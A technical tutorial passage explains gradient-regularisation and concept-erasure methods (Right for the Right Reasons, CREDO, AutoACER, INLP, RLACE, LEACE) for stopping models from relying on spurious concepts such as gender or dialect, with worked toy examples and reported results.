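Unlike augmentation and pairing, gradient regularisation doesn't need edited copies of the training examples. It adds a penalty to the training loss wherever a slight change in the concept would change the model's output, and it calculates the effect of that change from the model's derivatives. People have to mark the parts of the input that express the concept instead of writing edits.

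### The input gradient

Suppose a model takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, x₂, …) as input and outputs f(x). The partial derivative ∂f/∂xⱼ is the rate at which the output changes when xⱼ changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. The input gradient, ∇f(x), is the list of these derivatives. It describes how sensitive the model is to each input, but only very close to x.

We can treat the two numbers from the toy encoder, occupation and gender, as the input. With weights (1, 0.5), the score is x₁ + 0.5x₂, and its gradient is (1, 0.5) everywhere. The gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p) times that, so it varies with p. The derivative of p with respect to gender is 0.07 for the male surgeon, where p is 0.82, and 0.12 for the female surgeon, where p is 0.62. With weights (1, 0), this derivative is zero for everyone.

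### Penalising sensitivity to marked inputs

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, turned this into a training method. Each training example comes with a mask A, a list with a 1 for every input that should not matter and a 0 for every other input. The loss for one example is

−Σₖ yₖ ln pₖ + λ₁ Σⱼ (Aⱼ · ∂/∂xⱼ Σₖ ln pₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here pₖ is the probability the model gives to class k, and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, so −Σₖ yₖ ln pₖ is the ordinary loss. The λ₁ term sums the squared gradients at the masked inputs. The λ₂ term is a common penalty on large model weights θᵢ, which makes the whole function smoother.

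The formula uses the gradient of the log probabilities, summed over the classes. With two classes, the sum's derivative is (1 − 2p) times the derivative of the score, so the penalty is largest where the model is confident and zero where p is 0.5. For the toy classifier with weights (1, 0.5), masking gender gives a penalty of 0.101 for the male surgeon and 0.015 for the female surgeon, before multiplying by λ₁. Ross and colleagues also tried using only the log probability of the predicted class and got comparable results.

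The method shrinks the gradient at irrelevant inputs rather than enlarging it at relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large the gradient at relevant inputs should be. It also penalises the gradient at the inputs people mark as irrelevant, rather than deleting those inputs, because people's masks can be imprecise.

The main test, Decoy MNIST, adds a grey square to a random corner of each image in MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. In the training images, the shade of the square was 255 − 25y for the digit y, so a network could work out the digit from the shade alone. In the test images, the shade was random. The network got 98% right in training and 96% in testing on the ordinary images, but 99.6% in training and 55% in testing with the decoys. Masking the squares and adding the penalty returned test accuracy to its level on the ordinary images.

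The weight λ₁ is hard to choose by the usual method, which is to try several values and keep the one with the best accuracy on held-out validation data. If the validation data contain the same decoys as the training data, the model that relies on them most may score best. Ross and colleagues advise raising λ₁ until the penalty and the ordinary loss are roughly equal. A tenfold error in either direction made little difference in their test. If λ₁ is far too large, the ordinary loss becomes negligible and the model does no better than guessing.

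The method can work with masks for only a small share of the training examples. In another experiment, Ross and colleagues made small coloured images that obeyed two rules, either of which identified the class. Their network always learned the rule about the corner pixels. Penalising its gradients at the corners made it switch to the other rule, but only with masks for about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data. When every training batch included some images with masks, 50 masks were enough.

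"Right for the Right Reasons" also tests a method that needs no human masks. The method trains a model, masks the inputs where its gradients are largest, trains another model using that mask, and repeats this to get several accurate models that an expert can choose between. On Decoy MNIST, the first repetition restored the baseline accuracy, but by the last repetition the network had gone back to using some of the decoys.

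### The penalty as a pairing loss for tiny edits

Suppose an edit moves the input a small distance δ in a direction v. To a first approximation, the output changes by

f(x + δv) − f(x) ≈ δ (v·∇f(x))

where v·∇f(x) multiplies each derivative by the matching part of v and adds up the products. Squaring both sides gives

(f(x + δv) − f(x))² ≈ δ² (v·∇f(x))²

The left side is a squared version of the pairing loss in the previous section, so a gradient penalty is a pairing loss for infinitesimal edits. Much the same applies to a mask, which covers several inputs and doesn't specify a direction. If v moves each masked input up or down at random, the average of (v·∇f(x))² is the sum of the squared derivatives with respect to the masked inputs.

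Plain augmentation contains the same quantity. Take a squared-error loss, and replace each example with two copies, one at x + δv and one at x − δv, that keep the label y. The average loss is then approximately

(f(x) − y)² + δ² (v·∇f(x))² + δ² (f(x) − y)(vᵀHv)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The part containing H fades as the model comes to fit the labels, which leaves the ordinary loss and a gradient penalty with weight δ². For a small edit this weight is tiny, and the only way to raise it is to make the edit larger. A separate penalty has an adjustable weight, as pairing does. This may be part of the reason why pairing closed a gap that augmentation barely reduced in the experiments of Garg and colleagues.

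### Large edits and whole words

Real edits aren't infinitesimal. When an edit takes the input from x to x′, the change in output depends on the gradient along the whole path between them:

f(x′) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ (x′ − x)·∇f(x + t(x′ − x)) dt

The penalty acts on the gradient only at the training examples, so it can miss steep changes in the output between them. Suppose a gender input g is always +1 or −1, and a network's score is 10g, limited to the range −5 to 5. The score is flat around both values of g, so the gradient and the penalty are zero. Yet changing g from −1 to +1 raises the predicted probability from 0.007 to 0.993. A network with only two hidden units can represent this function.

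Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, argue that this problem arises in practice, because even in small image networks an imperceptible change to the input can drastically alter the gradient. They add that the original penalty works well only with a large λ₂, which also makes it harder for the model to learn from the relevant inputs. They instead move only the masked inputs, up to a distance r from the training example, and penalise the *largest* masked gradient in that region. If no gradient in the region is larger than G, then by the integral above no edit within it can change the output by more than G × r. In the gender example, any r above 0.5 would reach the steep stretch.

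Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so Ghitu and colleagues approximate it by sampling points at random, searching for the worst point, or calculating an upper bound. They report about 20% fewer test errors than earlier methods that use masks. They needed masks for only a fifth of the training examples, and they applied the method to models as large as BERT.

Text presents a further difficulty, because replacing a word is not a small change. A network represents each word by a vector, and the gradient describes the effect of changing that vector slightly, but no other word's vector is that close to the one for "he". We could estimate the effect of changing "he" to "she" by taking the dot product of the gradient and the difference between the two vectors, but the estimate may be poor, since the vectors can be far apart. It is also unnecessary if we know which word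 to substitute, because we can run the edited sentence through the model and measure the effect exactly.

Masks are a problem for text too. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that a mask is hard to specify when people can't interpret the individual inputs, such as the components of word vectors. A mask can cover the whole vector, but masking "actress" would penalise the model for using the person's profession as well as her gender.

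### Effects that should not be zero

Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors*, treat the gradient penalty as a special case of something more general. They ask how a network's output would change if somebody set one input to a chosen value, and call this the causal effect the network has learned. Experts often know something about the true effect. It may be zero, as with race in a decision about a loan, or it may always be positive, as with a test score in a decision about college admission. Their method, CREDO, trains the network to match this knowledge with the penalty

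(1/N) Σ max(0, ‖M ⊙ ∇f(x) − G(x)‖₁ − ε)

The sum runs over the N training examples. M marks the inputs that the expert knows about, and multiplying by it (⊙) drops the others from the gradient. G(x) contains the slopes the expert expects, ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences, and ε is a margin of error. If the expected slope is zero, this is essentially the penalty of Ross and colleagues, with absolute values in place of squares. Kancheti and colleagues match slopes rather than effects because experts are more likely to know the shape of an effect than its exact size.

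They also distinguish direct from total effects. In one of their examples, owning dogs lowers a person's body mass index only by making the person walk more. With the distance walked held fixed, dogs have no effect, so the direct effect is zero although the total effect is not. Write t for the number of dogs and z for the distance walked. Then the total effect has the slope

df/dt = ∂f/∂t + (∂f/∂z)(dz/dt)

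An ordinary gradient penalty controls only ∂f/∂t. To control the total effect of t, we would need to know how z responds to t and to assume that nothing unobserved influences both z and t.

Kancheti and colleagues applied CREDO to COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether people will reoffend within two years, and penalised any direct effect of race. For the input that marks African Americans, the typical deviation of the learned effect from zero fell from 0.055 to 0.016. Accuracy fell from 67.90% to 67.09%. The penalty did not cover other inputs that race affects, so the model could still use them. CREDO also relies on the expert being right.

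The method is convenient for COMPAS because race has its own columns in the table, so it is obvious which inputs to mark. It is hard to apply to a biography or a tweet, where no single input number stands for gender or dialect.

### Replacing the gradient with a full edit

Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, avoid both the mask and the tiny step by going back to edited copies. They also replace the expert's knowledge with an estimate. The first stage of their method, AutoACER, estimates how much each concept a affects the label:

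TE = Pr(y = 1 if a is set to 1) − Pr(y = 1 if a is set to 0)

The true value is zero for a spurious concept. The second stage trains the encoder h and the classifier c to minimise

ordinary loss + R × Σ [(c(h(x)) − c(h(x′))) − TE]²

where x′ is a copy of x with one concept changed, R is the weight of the penalty, and the sum runs over the concepts. For a spurious concept with a correct estimate, this is a pairing loss. For a concept that matters, the penalty is smallest when the edit changes the prediction by the estimated amount.

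AutoACER uses a graded estimate because a yes-or-no decision can lead to serious errors. Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma compared it with an earlier method by Mouli and Ribeiro, which decides which concepts are spurious and then removes them by counterfactual augmentation. On artificial text, the earlier method missed the spurious concept when its correlation was high and identified a useful one as spurious.

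The estimates also get worse as the correlation rises. In one dataset of tweets, the researchers expect the author's race to have no true effect on sentiment. The estimated effect was at most 0.02 when κ was 0.5, but between 0.31 and 0.37 when κ was 0.99.

In a simple case, the penalty provably works as long as the estimated effects are ranked correctly, even if their values are wrong. This case assumes a fixed encoder, separate features for the concepts, and a linear classifier whose weight vector is scaled to length 1. The penalty multiplies the size of each weight by 1/|TE|, where TE is the concept's estimated effect, so using a concept with a small estimated effect adds more to the loss. With one causal and one spurious concept and a strong enough penalty, the classifier with the lowest loss uses only the causal concept, provided that its estimated effect is the larger of the two.

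Even when the estimates wrongly rank the spurious concept above the causal one, a classifier that uses only the causal concept can have a smaller penalty than one that uses both. When scaled to length 1, the toy weights (1, 0.5) become (0.89, 0.45), and (1, 0) stays the same. The penalty is then smaller for (1, 0) as long as the spurious estimate is less than 4.2 times the causal estimate. However, this penalty applies to the weights, whereas the one used in practice trains the model to reproduce the estimated effect. An estimate of 0.3 for a spurious concept would therefore seem to train the model to use that concept.

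#### Three datasets

Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma tested AutoACER with κ between 0.5 and 0.99. The first dataset was artificial text made from lists of words. The label depended on whether a sentence contained words for fruit or for flowers, and on whether it contained praise or blame. Film genres such as "horror" had no effect on the label but correlated with praise and blame. The researchers left praise and blame out of the list of known concepts to make estimation harder. The second dataset contained images of the digits 3 and 4 against red or green backgrounds. The label depended on the combination of digit and colour, and the spurious concept was rotation.

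On the artificial text, AutoACER had the lowest ΔProb and the highest accuracy averaged over the examples that fit the correlation and those that break it. On the images, its accuracy was similar to that of most other methods and its ΔProb was much lower.

The success on artificial text is surprising because the estimated effects were ranked wrongly. At κ = 0.99, the estimated effect was 0.70 for genre, whose true effect is zero, and 0.29 for the fruit and flower words. Even when the researchers deliberately set the effect of genre to 1, ΔProb stayed near zero in at least one setting. They call this a form of self-correction and suggest that the theorem may explain it.

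The published formula suggests a simpler explanation. When an edit changes the output by d, the reverse edit changes it by −d. Unless the program also reverses the sign of TE, the two penalties are (d − TE)² and (−d − TE)². Their sum, 2d² + 2TE², is smallest at d = 0 whatever TE is. AutoACER would then work as a pairing loss for every concept, including the useful ones, and the quality of the TE estimates would hardly matter.

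#### Tweets rewritten by GPT-3

The third dataset, Twitter-AAE, contains real tweets. The main task is to predict whether a tweet is positive or negative. The concept is the race of the tweet's author, with the tweet's dialect, African-American or Standard American English, as a proxy. Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma used 10,000 tweets, asked GPT-3 to rewrite them in the other dialect, and trained BERT on the results.

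Here the earlier method correctly identified race as spurious, so the comparison was between augmentation and AutoACER's penalty. Augmentation gave the highest average accuracy across the groups, but its ΔProb was higher than that of ordinary training, which means that adding copies with the dialect changed made the model rely more on dialect. AutoACER had the lowest ΔProb and about the same accuracy as ordinary training. Using both together kept most of the accuracy gain and brought ΔProb below that of ordinary training.

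The researchers could not explain why augmentation improved accuracy. The gain disappeared when they halved the set of original tweets before augmenting it, but remained when they kept all the tweets and used a random half of the augmented set in each round of training. This suggests that the model benefited from the additional text rather than from additional training steps. If so, accuracy on the unusual groups can rise for reasons unrelated to removing the concept, so it is worth measuring ΔProb as well.

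GPT-3's edits were imperfect. When it rewrote a tweet about eating at Cracker Barrel, for example, it changed the dialect but also added an exclamation mark and a hashtag. AutoACER's low ΔProb partly reflects training on the same kind of edits that the researchers used to measure it. Augmentation also used these edits in training, so this doesn't explain the difference between the two methods.

On a fourth dataset, of online comments, the researchers made the edits by deleting words on a list. All the methods had a ΔProb of 0.10 or less, and AutoACER brought it close to zero. The researchers warn that AutoACER may not work when the label produces the text, as when a film's rating shapes its review, because their way of estimating effects assumes that the text produces the label.

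A pairing loss can miss two gender features that cancel out in the output. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) uses pairs of examples that differ in one spurious attribute and compares the contribution of each feature, meaning the feature multiplied by its weight in the final layer. The contributions of the two gender features still differ within a pair, so the comparison can detect them. The method then uses these differences to correct the direction of training.

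### Penalising a direction inside the network

Some concepts affect the whole input. A mask for the brightness of an X-ray would have to cover every pixel, including the ones that show the bones. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2024), in *From Hope to Safety*, therefore apply the penalty to the representation. They take the numbers a(x) that one layer of the network produces, and a direction h in which those numbers move when the concept is present. Writing f̃ for the rest of the network, they penalise

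(∇f̃(a(x))·h)²

The derivation is the same as the earlier one, with h in place of v. The penalty is close to zero when a small step along h in the representation leaves the output unchanged. Finding h requires only a label on each example for whether the concept is present. The layers up to a(x) stay frozen during training, because h would otherwise stop representing the concept.

They tested this with four artefacts that a network can use as shortcuts. Three were artificial: raised brightness in X-rays of hands, a message hidden in the pixel values of photographs of skin lesions, and a timestamp on ordinary photographs. The fourth, collars, occurred naturally in photographs of celebrities. The task there was to predict hair colour, and people wearing collars were less often blond. The table gives the accuracy (%) of VGG-16, an image network, on pictures that contain the artefact.

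| Artefact | No correction | Input penalty with mask | Penalty on a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 49.8 | 49.8 | 77.7 |
| Hidden message | 34.9 | 42.8 | 57.0 |
| Timestamp | 43.5 | 49.6 | 62.6 |
| Collar | 82.8 | 91.2 | 92.6 |

The input penalty didn't help with brightness, where the mask covered the whole image. The penalty on a direction restored nearly all the accuracy lost to brightness, but only about half of the accuracy lost to the hidden message. On clean pictures, VGG-16 lost at most 1.9 points, but two other networks lost up to 5.5. Dreyer and colleagues attribute such losses to useful concepts that overlap with the unwanted one inside the network.

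With VGG-16, suppressing the direction in the representation outright worked about as well as the penalty when the concept was brightness or the timestamp, but for collars it reduced accuracy on *clean* pictures from 93.7% to 56.6%.

The penalty can also target a single class, so that a network stops using timestamps to recognise a fish but can still use similar features to recognise a digital clock. It slows training less than the input penalty does, adding about 20% to the training time of VGG-16 rather than 73%.

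The method depends on having the right direction, however. For the artificial artefacts, Dreyer and colleagues could check the direction by adding the artefact to a picture and seeing how the representation moved. Directions from standard classifiers, trained to separate pictures with the artefact from pictures without it, had a similarity of less than 0.6 to the true movement, where 1 means that they point the same way. A direction based on the correlation between each number in the representation and the concept label scored above 0.9 and gave the best accuracy after correction in all three cases.

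If the gender direction is inaccurate, a strong penalty can push training towards using gender. In the toy encoder, the true gender direction is (0, 1). Suppose we use (0.6, 0.8) instead, which has a similarity of 0.8 to it. The clean classifier, with weights (1, 0), now has a penalty of 0.6² = 0.36. A classifier with weights (1, −0.75) has a penalty of (0.6 − 0.6)² = 0, although it relies on gender more heavily than the classifier we wanted to correct, and in the opposite direction.

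Researchers have begun to use both kinds of penalty with transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) includes a vision transformer among its medical image models. It uses the input penalty for artefacts with a definite location, such as a plaster next to a skin lesion, and the penalty on a direction for all artefacts. It also describes tools that find and label affected images semi-automatically, which would reduce the work of making masks and labels. It found that the choice of layer matters, because a direction in the later layers of a network could identify chest X-rays that showed a pacemaker, but a direction in the earlier layers could not.

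### Satisfying the penalty while still using the concept

If training minimises a particular measure of reliance, a low value of that measure is weak evidence that the reliance has gone. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, tested this on Decoy MNIST. They measured how strongly a network's predictions depended on the decoy square in three ways: the input gradient; GradCAM, which works from the activity in a late layer; and LIME, which hides parts of the image and measures how the prediction changes.

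| Measure of reliance on the decoy | No correction | With the input-gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 23.1% | 0.0% |
| GradCAM | 38.7% | 13.3% |
| LIME | 59.8% | 32.1% |

The gradient fell to zero, but the GradCAM and LIME measures fell by only about half or two thirds. Either the network was still using the decoy in a way that the gradient doesn't reveal, or GradCAM and LIME were unreliable. The second explanation has some support, since test accuracy rose from 78.9% to 98.8%, the same as the network achieved on images without decoys. Friedrich and colleagues also found that the three methods sometimes contradicted each other, and that GradCAM could fail to highlight the decoy in a network that was clearly using it.

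Test accuracy can show whether the penalty worked only if the concept and the label are not correlated in the test data. On real photographs of skin lesions, the penalty reduced the gradient measure from 33.2% to 16.6%, but LIME's measure fell only slightly, from 63.6% to 58.9%. Test accuracy went from 88.4% to 88.1%. There were no versions of these photographs without the artefacts to compare against, so it is hard to say how much the penalty helped.

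The penalty was fairly robust to incomplete masks. On Decoy MNIST, it raised test accuracy by 19.6 points with incomplete masks and 19.9 with complete ones. A method that added edited images to the training data gained 20 points from complete edits but only 6.7 from incomplete ones, because part of the decoy remained in the images. On a harder version with pictures of clothing, incomplete masks reduced the penalty's gain from 31.1 points to 24.2. The penalty also needed only a few dozen masks, far fewer than the number of edits the other method needed.

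Someone has to notice a shortcut before they can mask it. After Friedrich and colleagues penalised a model for using the coloured patches beside skin lesions, GradCAM highlighted the dark corners of the photographs, which may be another shortcut and which nobody had marked.

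## How does nullspace projection remove a concept without editing the input?

Nullspace projection deletes the direction of a probe trained only on examples labelled with the value of the concept, such as biographies marked as describing a man or a woman. It requires no edited copies or masks. This made it attractive for concepts such as dialect, which people can label more easily than rewrite. It also leaves the encoder unchanged, so people can apply it with little compute to a model that somebody else has trained.

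### The nullspace of a probe

A linear probe with weights w gives a representation z the score w·z, and the sign of the score determines the probe's prediction. The nullspace of w is the set of all z for which w·z = 0.

If the representation has only two numbers, we can draw w as an arrow from the origin. Its nullspace is the straight line through the origin at right angles to the arrow. This line is also the probe's decision boundary, with "man" on one side and "woman" on the other. Nullspace projection moves every point to the nearest point on the line, by multiplying it by

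P = I − wwᵀ/‖w‖²

where I is the identity matrix and ‖w‖² is the squared length of w. Written out, this is

Pz = z − (w·z/‖w‖²) w

If w = (1, 2) and z = (3, 1), the score w·z is 5 and ‖w‖² is also 5, so we subtract w once and get (2, −1). The new score is 2 − 2 = 0. Projection gives every other point a score of zero too, so this probe can no longer separate men from women. Projecting a second time changes nothing, because the points are already on the line where the score is zero.

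Each projection removes one of the representation's hundreds of dimensions, because the nullspace of one probe has one dimension fewer than the whole space.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Deleting one probe's direction doesn't stop a new probe from finding another. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore repeat the projection, a method they call iterative nullspace projection, or INLP:

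1. Run every labelled example through the encoder and keep the representations.
2. Train a linear probe to predict the concept from them.
3. Compute P from the probe's weights and multiply every representation by it.
4. Train a new probe on the projected representations and project again. Stop when a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common value.
5. Retrain the last linear layer of the model for the main task, using the projected representations.

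The weights of each new probe are orthogonal to those of the earlier probes, because the projected data no longer vary along those probes' directions. The product of all the projections is therefore itself a projection, and for a concept with two values, n rounds remove at most n dimensions.

For fairness, Ravfogel and colleagues refine the method by training the probe in each round only on examples from one randomly chosen occupation. Otherwise, gender may be unreadable across all the biographies together but still readable among the nurses alone.

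### When one projection is enough

In the toy encoder, the method works best when occupation and gender are uncorrelated. Suppose there are 250 people in each of four groups, male surgeons, female surgeons, male nurses and female nurses, so κ is 0.5. We train a gender probe with weight a on the occupation number and weight b on the gender number. Its score in favour of the correct gender is b + a for half of the people and b − a for the other half. Because the loss curve bends upwards, the average loss at these two scores is higher than the loss at b, unless a is zero. Training therefore gives the weights (0, b).

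The projection keeps the occupation number and sets the gender number to zero. Male and female surgeons both become (1, 0), and all nurses become (−1, 0). A new gender probe can be at most 50% accurate, so INLP stops after one round. The occupation classifier with weights (1, 0) gives the same scores as before. The classifier with weights (1, 0.5) now gives both male and female surgeons a score of 1, so its ΔProb falls from 0.20 to zero.

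This result depends on the balance between the groups. If κ were 0.8, occupation would help predict gender, and the probe could also put weight on the occupation number.

### Gender in word embeddings

The idea of deleting a gender direction is older than INLP. Bolukbasi and colleagues applied it to word vectors in 2016. As Ravfogel and colleagues describe it, the method took the differences between pairs such as "he" and "she", found the main directions of these differences, and removed those directions from words that should be neutral. In 2019 Gonen and Goldberg showed that this only hid the bias, and that the vectors still contained the gender information.

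INLP learns its directions from labelled words rather than from pairs chosen by hand. Ravfogel and colleagues tested it on the 150,000 most common words in the GloVe word embeddings. They labelled the 7,500 words furthest towards "he" as male-biased and the 7,500 furthest towards "she" as female-biased, and added 7,500 neutral words. At first, a linear classifier separated the male-biased from the female-biased words perfectly. Ten rounds of INLP reduced its accuracy to 54.4%, whereas deleting ten hand-picked differences, such as "he" minus "she", reduced it only to 80.7%. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) reports a later test of this older method, in which deleting up to ten directions barely changed accuracy.

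After 35 rounds of INLP, the linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender had fallen to 49.3%. Male and female first names no longer differed significantly in how close they were to words about careers and families, or about mathematics and art. But a small neural network could still recover the gender label 85.0% of the time. Occupation names also kept many of their old neighbours. The correlation between an occupation's original gender bias and the share of its neighbours with that bias only fell from 0.852 to 0.734.

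The projected embeddings also agreed better with people's judgements of which words are similar, with the correlation rising from 0.373 to 0.489. Most of this improvement seems to come from having fewer dimensions rather than from removing gender. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) reports an average correlation of 0.447 after projecting along 35 random directions instead.

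### The biographies

*Bias in Bios* was a harder test because the projected representations also had to work for a main task, predicting which of 28 occupations each person had. Ravfogel and colleagues used the 393,423 biographies that were still online, and represented them as word counts, summed FastText word vectors, or BERT's output. They left FastText and BERT unchanged.

They measured bias in each occupation as the difference between the shares of women and men whose occupation the classifier identified correctly. For surgeons in De-Arteaga and colleagues' study, for example, the gap was 0.71 − 0.545 = 0.165. They then took the root mean square of the gaps across all occupations.

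| Representation | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 78.2 | 80.1 | 0.203 | 0.124 |
| FastText | 78.1 | 73.0 | 0.184 | 0.089 |
| BERT | 80.9 | 75.2 | 0.184 | 0.095 |

Projection reduced the gap by between 39% and 52%. Before projection, the gap closely followed the share of women in each occupation, with a correlation of 0.896 for the summed word vectors. INLP reduced the correlation to 0.425. De-Arteaga and colleagues had reached only 0.71 by deleting names and pronouns from the text, so projection did better here, even though it left those words in the biographies.

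Accuracy fell by about five points for two of the three representations. The researchers ran 300 rounds on BERT, whose standard representation has 768 numbers, so they may have deleted more than a third of its dimensions. In a separate test on tweets, INLP lowered accuracy by one point when sentiment and dialect were uncorrelated, but by 17 points when κ was 0.8.

### Why INLP needs so many rounds

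Deleting a good probe's direction can leave the concept readable. Suppose a representation has two numbers, each equal to the person's gender (+1 or −1) plus random noise, with a noise variance of 1 in the first number and 4 in the second. The best linear probe weights the two numbers in the ratio 4 to 1, because the first is less noisy. If the noise is normally distributed, the probe is right 87% of the time.

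After projection onto this probe's nullspace, the average representations of men and women still differ. They move from (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to about (−0.18, 0.71) and (0.18, −0.71), and a new probe can predict gender with 65% accuracy. A second round of projection would reduce accuracy to chance, but only by deleting the whole representation.

It would have been better to delete the direction (1, 1), in which the two averages differ. What remains is then the difference between the two numbers, in which gender cancels out. Haghighatkhah and colleagues call this mean projection. If μ₁ and μ₀ are the average representations of the two groups, and d = μ₁ − μ₀, they use

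P = I − ddᵀ/‖d‖²

On the GloVe embeddings, one mean projection reduced a linear gender classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, while INLP needed 14 rounds to reach about the same level. Mean projection also disturbed the rest of the space less. Haghighatkhah and colleagues checked the three nearest neighbours of 40 random words and found that mean projection changed 8 of the 120, compared with 43 for INLP.

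The usual probe in iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a support vector machine, depends mostly on the examples near the border between the groups, so it misses how the rest are distributed. Using each group's average takes every example into account, but a few extreme examples can pull the average away from where most of the group lies. A kind of multidimensional median would avoid this, but it is very slow to compute for data with hundreds of dimensions.

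### Finding the direction with an adversarial game

*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* looks for the best directions to delete by setting up a game. One side chooses a projection P that deletes at most k directions and tries to make the probe's loss as high as possible. The other side chooses the probe's weights w and tries to make the loss as low as possible:

min over w, max over P, of Σ loss(c, w·Pz)

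where c is the concept label. If the loss is the squared error, the solution is to delete the direction of the covariance between the representation and the label, which for a binary concept is the direction d. Logistic regression, the more usual probe for a binary concept, has no such formula. The researchers' method for it, RLACE, improves the probe a little, then the projection, and so on in turn. During the search it allows mixtures of projections, which makes the problem easier to solve.

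On GloVe, deleting one direction was enough to bring the gender classifier down to nearly 50%, while INLP had not got there after 20. On the biographies, with BERT unchanged, the difference was larger still:

| Method | Directions deleted | Gender accuracy (%) | Occupation accuracy (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.32 | 79.14 | 0.145 |
| INLP | 1 | 98.98 | 79.09 | 0.137 |
| INLP | 100 | 53.21 | 71.94 | 0.099 |
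| RLACE | 1 | 52.48 | 78.86 | 0.109 |

The first INLP projection deleted the direction of a gender probe that was over 99% accurate, but the next probe was almost as good. In 2020 Ravfogel and colleagues took results like this to mean that gender was spread over dozens or hundreds of directions. RLACE later stopped linear probes from finding gender by deleting one well-chosen direction, which lowered occupation accuracy by 0.3 points, compared with 7.2 for INLP. Even with gender unreadable to a linear probe, however, the gap in how the occupation classifier treated men and women fell by only a quarter.

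### Why equal averages defeat linear probes

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, explained why one direction is enough. They proved that a representation has linear guardedness exactly when every number in it has zero covariance with the concept. For a binary concept with c = 1 in a share p of the examples,

Cov(z, c) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

so zero covariance means that the two groups have the same average representation.

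If two groups have the same average representation, no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess under the usual training losses. A linear probe gives each representation z the score w·z + b, so the two groups also have the same average score. The usual losses are convex, meaning that their curves bend upwards, so the average loss within a group is never lower than the loss at the group's average score. Replacing every score with the shared average, which amounts to a constant guess, therefore never raises the loss.

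The converse also holds. Start with a logistic probe that ignores the representation (w = 0) and gives everyone the best constant probability, p. The derivative of its average loss with respect to w is

p E[z] − E[cz] = −Cov(z, c)

where E denotes an average over the examples. If the covariance isn't zero, a small step in its direction lowers the loss, so some linear probe does beat the constant guess.

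The theorem is about convex losses, which differ slightly from accuracy. Suppose a representation is a single number that is always 0 for men, and for women is −1 nine times out of ten and 9 otherwise. Both groups average 0, so a probe trained with a convex loss learns nothing. Yet the rule "woman if below −0.5" is right for all the men and 90% of the women. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about measures based on ranking, where a linear score can still be informative after the group averages are equal.

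### The smallest change that works

A linear map P gives linear guardedness whenever it sends the covariance to zero, that is, when P Cov(z, c) = 0. Many maps do this, including one that replaces everything with zeros. LEACE, which stands for least-squares concept erasure, is the map r that changes the representation least. It minimises

E‖r(z) − z‖² subject to Cov(r(z), c) = 0

and the solution is

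r(z) = z − W⁺QW(z − E[z])

W rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction and are uncorrelated. Q projects onto the directions that covary with the concept after this rescaling, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula uses only averages and covariances, so it needs no iterative training. The same map is also the best one for any other distance measure that comes from an inner product.

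For a binary concept, the formula reduces to

r(z) = z − [w·(z − E[z]) / (w·d)] d

where w contains the weights of the best least-squares probe for the concept. LEACE therefore moves each point along d, the direction used in mean projection, but the best probe's score determines how far.

We can compare the methods on the example with two noisy numbers, where w is proportional to (4, 1) and d to (1, 1):

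| Method | What it subtracts from z | Average squared change | Accuracy of a new gender probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (w·z / w·w) w | 2.6 | 65% |
| INLP, two rounds | All of z | 7.0 | 50% |
| Mean projection | (d·z / d·d) d | 4.5 | 50% |
| LEACE | (w·z / w·d) d | 3.6 | 50% |

Mean projection gives both numbers equal weight when computing how far to move a point, so the noise in the second number moves points more than necessary. LEACE gives the second number less weight.

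This advantage may not matter if we retrain the classifier after the projection. In the example, mean projection and LEACE both leave only the difference between the two numbers, on different scales. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves the general result that two projections that delete the same directions lead to exactly the same predictions if we retrain a linear classifier without any penalty on its weights.

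The choice of projection method does matter if the rest of the model stays frozen. Belrose and colleagues deleted part-of-speech information from every layer of the language model LLaMA-7B. Its loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with a method that extends mean projection to several classes. Deleting the same number of random directions had no effect.

Elazar and colleagues used INLP in their amnesic probing experiments to test whether BERT relied on parts of speech. Belrose and colleagues repeated the test with 18 coarse categories. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 dimensions and still left the categories partly readable, whereas LEACE deleted 17. When they applied LEACE, BERT's accuracy at predicting words changed only mildly for interventions before the eighth layer and fell most at the eleventh. INLP had its largest effect at the sixth. INLP therefore probably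 did some of its damage by deleting so many dimensions, as Kumar and colleagues' objection would suggest.

Mean projection is now also common in steering language models. To remove an unwanted behaviour, people find the difference between the model's average activations with and without it, then delete the part of the activations that lies along that direction. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, prove that this is the same as LEACE if the activations have already been rescaled to vary equally in every direction.

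### What the guarantee covers

LEACE's guarantee applies to linear classifiers. After RLACE had reduced linear classifiers to chance at predicting gender from GloVe embeddings, nonlinear ones could still predict it with over 90% accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues advise passing the projected representation only to a linear classifier, such as the last layer of a network.

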